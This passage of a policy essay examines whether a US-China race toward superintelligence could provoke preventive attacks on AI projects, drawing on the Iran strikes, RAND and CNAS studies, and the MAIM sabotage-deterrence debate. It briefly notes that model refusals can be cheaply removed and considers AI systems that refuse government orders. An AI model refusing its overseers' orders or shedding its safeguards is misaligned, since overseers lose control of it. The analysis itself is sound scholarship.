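In the numerical example, this is like a fall in s, the chance of finding proof. An attack meant to remove a threat can therefore leave the attacker less able to tell whether the threat has gone, and more inclined to attack again. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 but failed to agree on verification and the stockpile, among other issues. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again before the end of the month.

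This second war shows that a country without nuclear weapons can do great harm to others when it retaliates. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not settle the conflict, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), and the United States has blockaded Iranian ports. Analysts had warned for years that Iran might close the strait, so the attackers either discounted the danger or accepted it. That supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that conventional retaliation does not reliably deter such attacks.

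It is still unclear whether the attacks have strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb. Its refusal to admit inspectors could mean that it is hiding a weapons programme, or that it fears inspections would help its enemies choose targets. There is no public evidence that it has built a weapon. President Trump says that Iran has been unable to do anything with the bombed sites, but in late November he named another site, Pickaxe Mountain, as the target of any new strike, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*.

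Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, report that Washington and Tehran are each acting as if time were on their side. This gives neither side a preventive reason to resume fighting, unlike in 1914, when several governments thought they should fight soon. Israel seems less patient. In early December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the Israeli government had been weighing new strikes, and that Trump thought they would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government. Bas and Coe's model would predict an attack if Israeli leaders came to believe that Iran was secretly enriching its remaining uranium, and the IAEA currently cannot tell them whether they are right.

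## The argument that an AI race could lead to preventive attack

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Several writers think that a race between the two countries could lead one to attack the other's AI projects, even though both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. By contrast, the countries whose nuclear programmes Israel and the United States have bombed had no nuclear weapons.

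### Why a race might provoke an attack

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually argue that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, so America must not come second. Katzke and Futerman reply that China and Russia can reason the same way. If the advantage would be decisive, an American project threatens their survival, and they have a reason to attack it before it succeeds. American advocates have also given them grounds for alarm. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

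A nuclear war would threaten the attacker's survival as much as the American project did. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an attacker might try a limited strike with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would be gambling that the United States also wanted to avoid a nuclear war and would limit its response.

They see only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

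- **China and Russia do not realise what superintelligence could do.** In that case they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- **The United States hides its progress.** This is unlikely, because energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers would reveal such a large project.
- **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning.** The race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

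Spying creates a related dilemma. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

This argument is a strong reply to people who already believe that superintelligence would be decisive. It is less useful for estimating how likely an attack is, because China might hold back if it expects to stay close behind or trusts its nuclear deterrent to survive.

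An example from the same paper, slightly extended, shows how the risk of attack could affect the decision to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, an outcome they consider just as bad. On these figures they will build it. But if building it also had more than about an 11% chance of provoking a ruinous war, the combined risk would exceed 20% and holding back would be safer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study of the race, also finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

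Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, bases a similar warning on Fearon's commitment problem. A state that breaks a treaty can normally expect to lose trade and military partners, which gives others some reason to trust its promises. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less to fear from breaking them. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. Its rival might be content with a share of the resulting wealth, but could not rely on a promise to provide it. Delaney calls the likely result "pre-emptive war", though it would be preventive.

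In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney is about 70% confident that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it will mount attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. Together these imply a 42% chance of an effective preventive attack. The attacks could be untraceable cyberattacks or sabotage, so this is not an estimate of the chance of war. Delaney also considers assassinations, missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics, but thinks the more extreme methods much less likely.

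### Why RAND expects war to be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They keep this conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables they use in a newsletter, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*:

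1. what kind of power shift leaders expect;
2. how well each method of prevention would work;
3. what each method would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The last variable includes a future in which the rival never attacks but uses its strength to make excessive demands. The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead. Even then, they would have to believe that an attack could work without starting a general war.

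This is closer to Delaney's estimate than it seems, because Burdette and Demelash could be right that war is unlikely even if Delaney is right that sabotage is fairly likely. But Delaney's figure counts only sabotage that causes a delay of at least six months, and sabotage on that scale might be hard to keep below the threshold of war. Burdette and three colleagues at RAND later included preventive war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

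### Why a monopolist might be likelier to attack

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is surprising, because a state facing a rival's monopoly might lose its independence, while a monopolist that failed to act would only have to accept a rival as an equal.

The asymmetry makes sense if the monopolist has better information and better weapons. It already knows that AGI works and what it can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The monopolist may also be able to use AGI to find targets, break into computer networks and defend itself. It would also be attacking a weaker rival instead of a stronger one.

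A simple calculation shows how these advantages could outweigh the smaller stake. Suppose a state that does nothing has a probability *q* of suffering a loss *v*, and an attack has a probability *s* of preventing that loss. Attacking is worthwhile if *q* × *s* × *v* is greater than what the state would lose by attacking. The figures below are illustrative.

| Purpose of the attack | *v* | *q* | *s* | Expected benefit | Cost | Does attack pay? |
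|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a rival's monopoly | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 | No |
| Preserve a monopoly | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3 | Yes |
| Preserve a monopoly against a rival likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 8 | No |

The last row shows that an attack by a monopolist can be more likely than other kinds of attack and still be unlikely. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly.

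The asymmetry also affects when the danger would be greatest. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, divides the competition into four phases: first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is about to get it, then one has it, and finally both do. Most warnings about preventive attack concern the second phase, when a rival could still stop the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the third phase is more dangerous, and the leader is more likely than its rival to attack.

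### How large a lead is and how long it might last

In late 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that American frontier AI models were a matter of months ahead of Chinese ones. The real gap was probably wider, because the leading American companies had stronger models that they had not released. Still, a government that saw its own companies a few months behind could reasonably hope to catch up after an American breakthrough.

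China also has less computing power for AI than the United States, which limits what it could gain by espionage. If spies stole an American model that could do AI research by itself, and China had a tenth of America's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many copies. Delaney lists China's confidence that it could follow quickly as a reason not to attack, but notes that a shortage of computing power might leave China uncompetitive even with the same models.

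A short lead can also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a rival starts three months behind and keeps its pace while the leader doubles its own. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the rival has made 12, so the gap has grown from 3 months to 15. If the rival can copy the leader's methods, the gap will grow less or not at all.

A state that leads in AI does not necessarily lead in military power. Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes be unable to. Clark concludes that slow adoption would reduce the pressure to attack, because governments would think they had time to catch up. By this reasoning, a three-month lead in models matters little if an army needs three years to use them. The lead would matter more in cyber operations, where a new model may be useful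 almost at once.

### What a rival could see

A government can learn a lot about another country's data centres from satellite images and public records, but Delaney points out that these sources do not show which algorithms the centres run or how capable the resulting AI is. Governments would know even less if companies waited longer to release their best models, though spies inside a leading company could provide some of the missing information. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of their abilities are often wrong. After a secret cyberattack, a government could even enter a crisis without knowing that its own systems were compromised.

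CNAS warns that its four phases could be hard to distinguish if the arrival of AGI is not a distinct event and outsiders cannot observe it. A government might not know whether its rival was about to have AGI or already had it, and so could not tell how much time it had left.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks. Attackers have acted on weak evidence before, as in Iraq in 2003, but they expected to win easily. A government that was unsure about the threat but sure that its rival had nuclear weapons would have more reason to wait.

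Beliefs about AGI in China may also differ from those in Silicon Valley. Stokes judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does America's, and might never do so. Delaney observes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts make an attack less likely for now. If the doubts proved wrong, Chinese leaders might be surprised and have to decide quickly whether to attack.

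Clark sees an uncomfortable choice for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are better able to prepare for it but may also be more willing to use force. Conversely, Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may also fail to guard against losing control of AI.

One response is to shorten the period of doubt by developing AGI faster, which Sarah Kreps argues could make relations between the powers more stable (Kreps et al.). That would help if doubt is the main danger. But if a country with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker, clear proof that one country had AGI could begin the more dangerous period.

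### Targets inside a nuclear-armed state

AI development currently depends on large, visible buildings, which makes it look easy to attack. Delaney considers computing power very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that much of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen huge sites. Katzke and Futerman expect that extreme security measures to keep a project secret could concentrate the work and leave it more exposed to a single attack.

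Destroying some of the sites might not stop a rival's programme. If the rival had 30 equal data centres and could continue its main project on 10, an attacker would have to disable at least 21. Bombing a data centre also does not remove a trained model if copies exist elsewhere, whereas Israel's raid on Osirak destroyed a reactor that Iraq could not replace. Bombing would mostly delay the programme. A cyberattack might delay it less, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that one would be enough to stop it.

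Most American and Chinese data centres are, or will be, on home soil, which the Modern War Institute thinks protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. But those data centres were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, not on American soil, and Iran was already fighting the United States. The strikes show that a government at war will treat data centres as targets, but not that a government would start a war with a nuclear power to destroy them.

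Stokes wants the US government to prepare for the possibility that China makes a surprise breakthrough and gets close to AGI first. The CNAS report recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. The options include theft, cyberattack, and missile or bomb strikes, which are the most dangerous. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. That is plausible for a brief disruption but less so for an attack that makes China lose the race, since Chinese leaders would judge it by its effect as well as its method.

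The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded angrily in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, calling talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and reminding Washington that both countries are nuclear powers. It also suggested that such ideas could enter official policy, since CNAS has long advised the US government. A contingency plan for Chinese AGI can thus give China a reason to fear an American attack, which is an example of the security dilemma. The reaction suggests that China's leaders would find it hard to treat an attack on their data centres as a minor incident, though it does not show what they would do.

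### If an intelligence explosion were obvious

Rendall and colleagues think states are unlikely to fight a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they make an exception for an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, at increasing speed. If one side could see this happening in the other's leading systems, it might risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They compare this with the American response to Soviet missiles in Cuba. The comparison supports the idea that leaders will run a serious risk of war, but Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, and AI offers no equally obvious middle course.

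The exception also depends on timing. Delaney notes that China might miss an extremely fast takeoff, while a very slow one might give the United States no decisive advantage. Suppose the threatened state needs *n* months to notice the explosion, and then either *d* months to prepare an attack or *r* months to copy or counter the technology. If the rival gains a decisive advantage after *T* months, an attack is the only remedy that works in time when

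*n* + *d* < *T* < *n* + *r*.

If *n* is 6, *d* is 3 and *r* is 24, this covers any explosion that takes between 9 and 30 months. If better intelligence cut *n* to 1, the range would be 4 to 25 months. The threatened state could then respond peacefully to some slow explosions that might otherwise have led it to attack, but could attack in time to stop some fast ones it would otherwise have missed.

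Governments may find it hard to tell when an intelligence explosion has begun. Delaney points out that automated research is a matter of degree, so the leading country could add computing power in small steps without giving its rival a clear reason to act. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. This change could be the start of an explosion or could soon level off, and a rival government would find it hard to tell which.

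Exercises offer some hints about how people might act under this pressure. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the countries that fall behind regularly end up in direct military conflict. Its designers think a country that had fallen behind would feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected it from whoever deployed the new AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players advised a simulated US national security adviser on a crisis over AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, although they had to rely on unverified claims about AI capabilities.

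This result supports Burdette and Demelash's view that leaders' beliefs matter greatly. It is weak evidence of how often real governments would attack, because the designers of a game decide how powerful its AI will be and the players do not risk their own cities. Players also do not hear the months of warnings from generals and allies that a real president would.

### How Taiwan could combine several motives

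China claims Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Fear of American AI could help cause such a war without being a sufficient reason by itself. Suppose Chinese leaders value control of Taiwan at 7 and a serious delay to American AI at 5, and expect the harm to them from a war to be 10 on the same scale. Neither aim alone would justify a war, but their combined value of 12 would. An American government might similarly fight partly to defend Taiwan and partly to keep the chip factories out of Chinese hands. By Levy's test, historians might never agree that the war was preventive, even if it would not have happened without the fear of AI.

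China could also slow the United States without striking American soil. A blockade of Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips, and China might lose less than America because US export controls already restrict its access to the best ones. But a blockade would not disable chips that American companies had already installed, so it would do more to slow a race lasting several years than to stop an intelligence explosion already under way in existing data centres.

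A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI could still spread to AI projects. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting. Each government would have accepted many of the consequences that had restrained it in peacetime, though it would still have to fear nuclear escalation. Leaders who would never have started a war over AI might then attack the other side's data centres along with other military targets.

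## Proposals for keeping an AI race from ending in attack

The argument that a new technology leads to preventive attack depends on several premises all being true, so a government can try to avoid an attack by making any one of them false. The main proposals for AI target different premises.

| Proposal | What it tries to make false |
|---|---|
| Threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance | A rival will dare to build a technology that could break other states' deterrents |
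| Protecting AI projects and threatening retaliation | An attack would stop or delay the rival at a bearable cost |
| Preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons | The technology would let a rival disarm or ignore a deterrent |
| Committing to restraint | The rival cannot bind itself |
| Slowing development | Power would shift too fast for other states to respond |

A government cannot adopt all of these proposals, because some conflict. For example, threats of sabotage work only while AI projects remain vulnerable, and protecting those projects makes them less vulnerable.

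### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens other states however it turns out. If the rival controls the AI, it can subjugate them, and if it loses control, the AI itself endangers everyone. The regime has three steps:

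1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects.
2. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, other states disrupt it, using limited measures first and more forceful ones if the project continues.
3. States foresee this and do not make the bid.

Delaney points out that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect it to arise by default, and they also want governments to make it more stable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists ways to do so. Governments could discuss which projects they would find intolerable, agree on steps of escalation, accept inspections, and avoid shielding their AI projects so heavily that rivals take alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as temporary, lasting some years until states can verify one another's conduct.

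The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, and both rely on each side's vulnerability to restrain it. But nuclear deterrence lets states keep their weapons and threatens retaliation only after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before it has suffered any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, although it is preventive. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, while MAIM requires both sides to be able to strike first.

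A threat of sabotage is also weaker than a threat of retaliation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr observed in an earlier RAND essay that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having a rival wreck it. The earlier example of a weapons programme shows how much this matters. The weapon was worth 10 to the state building it and cost 3, and an attack did that state harm worth 10. A chance of more than 35% that its rival would find and stop the programme was enough to deter it. If the attack ended the programme but did no further harm, the programme would be worth

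10(1 − s) − 3 = 7 − 10s

and the chance of detection, s, would have to be above 70%. If the weapon were worth 100, s would have to be above 97%. The more decisive superintelligence seems, the more reliable sabotage has to be to discourage anyone from trying to build it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals threaten sabotage mainly in response to the most dangerous methods, that state has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also spend money on protection instead of research, and if it ignores repeated warnings, other states learn something about its intentions. These would be real benefits, but if the threats fail to deter the state, carrying them out means launching preventive attacks.

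Whether MAIM would prevent such attacks or make them normal depends on what would happen without it. Hendrycks and Khoja openly want norms to change, so that governments treat a bid for AI dominance as something close to an act of war and accept sabotage as self-defence. They argue that states will attack if nobody provides some order. If they are right, agreed steps and inspections could make the attacks fewer and smaller. But if RAND's researchers are right that war over AGI is unlikely, teaching governments to regard sabotage as legitimate could cause attacks.

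Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent has become discouraging, since the attacks of June 2025 left inspectors unable to account for Iran's uranium, and a second war followed within a year.

### Red lines and what a rival can see

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no red line that everyone can recognize, as they can the launch of a nuclear weapon, because a state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that what they call an intelligence recursion is such a line. A state would cross it by letting a huge number of AI systems design the next generation with full autonomy, rather than using AI to assist human researchers.

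*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out conditions that deterrence would have to meet. Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If it would take only days or weeks, they would want states to use inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

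Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they expect talks between governments to make it more precise. If talks fail, a small early act of sabotage would show that the other side has crossed a line.

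This reply works better for a government that knows its own limit and chooses to hide it than for one that is unsure how far a rival's project has automated its research. A project in which AI systems did 95% of the research might look much the same from outside as one in which they did all of it.

A separate objection is that rival AI projects are hard to observe. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could hide its data centres or spread the work over many sites, and that even an AI project in plain view is hard to judge. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* concludes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underrate this difficulty. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

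Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn what the laboratories are doing. They add that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would improve it. They are right that every race has this problem, but a doctrine of sabotage makes it more dangerous. A government that overestimates its rival's progress will usually waste money, and under that doctrine it may also attack.

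### Redundancy and escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild data centres, move its work elsewhere, or put it in places hard to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against all of this, they argue, would take so much effort that the defender would fall behind.

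That is a good case for being able to delay a rival, but MAIM would have to keep working for years. Suppose each act of sabotage delays the rival by six months. Holding it back for three years would take six successful operations. If each had a 10% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. The threat could also fail when it mattered most because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to stop them.

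Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the risk of escalation. A country threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate, which may deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might assume Chinese threats were a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, protects its AI projects and hides their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

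Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, although it does not depend on retaliation. A state can disrupt a project without being attacked first, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. They rely on gradual escalation to keep the conflict limited, but untraceable sabotage is a poor way to communicate. If the victim cannot tell whether an accident, a criminal or a foreign government caused the damage, it does not learn whose line it has crossed. Traceable sabotage would avoid this problem, but it would also show the victim whom to punish.

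Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down if China felt threatened and had already carried out effective sabotage. Combined with the earlier estimates for those two steps, this gives roughly a 25% chance that events unfold as MAIM predicts. Even then, Delaney thinks the arrangement would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly racing.

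### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Most critics of MAIM want to discourage attacks on AI projects. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to do this. A state can protect its projects so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rivals so that they feel less need to attack.

Protection includes hiding and hardening important sites, keeping spare capacity, and avoiding any single point whose loss would stop the whole effort. The state must spend money on this in advance, whether or not anyone ever plans an attack. It also has a great deal to protect, because an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. Protection deters least when an attack takes little money or risk. A missile strike is expensive and dangerous, so a low chance of success may deter it, but an attacker who risks almost nothing may try even when success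 is unlikely. Mueller also includes striking the attacker's weapons first in this category, though that would be another preventive attack.

Threats of punishment may be cheaper, since the United States and China already maintain large armed forces for other reasons, but it is hard to find a punishment that is both painful and believable. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI projects in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might willingly sacrifice its own project to stop the leader's. Retaliation therefore has to threaten something the attacker values more, and the harsher it is, the harder it is to believe that a government would carry it out in response to minor sabotage. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous may not be deterred at all.

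The case for reassurance is that a rival is harder to deter when the alternative to attacking looks worse. Japan in 1941 attacked a much stronger country because its leaders found peace intolerable, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected to lose decisively might feel the same. The United States could offer joint research or access to technology, be more open about its aims, or even leave its AI infrastructure exposed to attack. Exposure would reassure a rival by letting it punish later American misconduct, but only if the rival believed it could do serious damage. Rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. Reputation changes slowly, so a rival that already distrusts the United States will pay more attention to hostile actions than to friendly statements.

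The three approaches conflict with one another. A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility but makes the rival better able to attack. The weapons that make retaliation credible can look like preparations for a first strike. An attack on a rival's military AI would confirm the rival's worst suspicions.

A few measures avoid most of these conflicts. The ability to trace an attack strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone who does not attack, and spare capacity gives a state little extra offensive power. Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI if its rival is nervous. A government would give up almost nothing by following this advice, but AI companies that need investors have reasons to exaggerate, and they have more say in the matter than governments do.

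### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on the idea of protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think much of the danger comes from the expectation that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

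If the strategy works, attacking American AI projects will look futile, and a rival's breakthrough will look survivable. The second effect probably matters more for preventing war. A government that expects to cope with a rival's AGI has little reason to attack the project, even if it distrusts the rival's promises.

Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country could gain total dominance at any single moment. He concedes that leaders might act rashly if they believed otherwise.

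Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr therefore want the United States to harden its AI projects, while Hendrycks and Khoja think drastic hardening could provoke an attack. Both could be right, because the effect of hardening depends on its timing. Suppose a threatened state would lose 10 units if a rival became dominant and 3 units by attacking. An attack now has a 50% chance of preventing the rival's dominance, but that chance will fall to 20% once the rival has hardened its data centres.

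| How likely the rival's dominance seems | Benefit of attacking before hardening | Benefit of attacking after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the threatened state sees an 80% danger of domination while its rival is still hardening, it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes, because attacking is worth 4 now and will be worth only 1.6 later. If the rival finishes while the danger still seems to be 30%, attacking is never worthwhile, even if the threatened state later becomes certain that the rival will dominate it. Hardening is therefore much safer early on, when few leaders see the need to pay for it.

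### Promising not to use the advantage

The commitment problem would disappear if a state could convince its rivals that it would not exploit superintelligence against them. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States might do this. They define restraint as not threatening the survival of adversaries, even if AI made this easy. But an aggressive government would make the same promise to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready.

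Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 10 from dominating its rival, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either of them would lose 5 from a preventive war. The rival does not know which kind of government it faces.

A government can try to make its promise believable by ensuring that it would be penalized for breaking it, for instance by making the promise in public. In this example the penalty has to be at least 10, because an aggressive government would accept a smaller one and exploit its advantage anyway. A large enough penalty reassures the rival even if it can't tell which kind of government it faces, because both kinds would keep the promise. The usual penalties are damage to a country's reputation and the anger of its voters, but Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.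 Other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

Sunk costs are costs that a government pays whatever it does later. In other disputes they can be evidence of how much a government cares, as when it mobilises troops at great expense. They are no evidence of restraint here, because an aggressive government can match any payment that a restrained one would make. A restrained government would pay up to 5 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 15 because it would also gain dominance. Costs that fall due later have the same defect if the government must pay them however it behaves.

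A more promising proposal is a deposit that a government loses only if it misbehaves. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh the gains from dominance. The United States might also use its new power to take the chips back, though it would have to strike its adversary and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the adversary alone.

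Patell and Guest identify two problems that weaken all these signals. First, the sender grows more powerful. A $500 billion deposit would be enormous today, but much less so for a country whose economy AI had made ten times larger. A government's behaviour under today's constraints is also poor evidence of how it would behave without them. Second, intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and existing leaders may want more once they can have it. A costly signal in 2027 would reveal little about who will govern in 2031, although regular diplomacy could provide newer evidence.

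Patell and Guest's "foreclosure guarantee" would avoid both problems by removing the option of overpowering another country. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to do so, or that refuse to use them even when the government orders it. If the guarantee were permanent, it would still hold if the United States grew more powerful or changed leaders.

Problems with reliability and verification could undo a guarantee that a state's AI systems will not design weapons. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and someone with access to a model can remove its refusals cheaply. A system that will not design a weapon might still make a scientific discovery that leads to one, or help build a successor without the same limits. An adversary would have to verify the systems it knew about and also be satisfied that no others existed. Making the guarantee survive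 every later generation of AI would be dangerous because it could make a badly chosen rule permanent.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These weapons would have to recognise an attack correctly, but their owner might fake one to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler design, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace, would be harder to fool, but adversaries would still worry about the rest of the arsenal.

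### How doubt makes restraint easier

These obstacles are greatest when an adversary is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest argue that real adversaries would have doubts. An adversary might not be sure that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would want to use it against them.

Suppose an adversary would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that the United States would destroy it as an independent state, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that an American government with a decisive advantage would do so. If the adversary is certain that the United States will gain that advantage, American promises must reduce the 80% to below 20%. Suppose instead that it sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States will gain it if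 it is possible. The adversary's estimate of its chance of being destroyed is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. To bring that below 20%, promises only have to reduce the 80% to about 66%.

Weak measures could therefore be enough to prevent an attack while these doubts last. Patell and Guest suggest clearer limits on how the government uses AI, closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert action, and a requirement to consult Congress before a first strike. They think several such measures together might reassure an adversary, even though none would alone. The measures might also be needed only until the adversary caught up.

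But doubt may fade as the technology advances. If the adversary came to see the advantage as 90% likely, promises would have to reduce the 80% to about 22%, which is nearly as hard as if the advantage were certain. The signals can also backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons might reassure an adversary about American intentions but persuade it that such weapons are close.

This kind of restraint also protects only a rival's survival. A Chinese government that believed it was safe from conquest might still expect the United States to demand more over Taiwan or trade, and in Fearon's model fear of worse terms can be enough to cause a war. But a nuclear war would do far more harm than a worse trade agreement, so a believable promise about survival would still remove the strongest motive to attack.

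### Slowing the shift

Rivals would depend less on promises if power shifted slowly enough for them to respond. A government could, for example, make AI developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Powell showed that bargaining can fail when power shifts too far in one period, so spacing out the steps could in principle leave more time for a settlement.

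The effect depends on who has to wait. An American law could bind companies under American jurisdiction, but not their Chinese competitors. Suppose each new generation of AI takes 90 days to build and China starts one generation behind.

| Who waits 90 days between generations | American progress after 360 days | Chinese progress after 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 generations | 3 generations |
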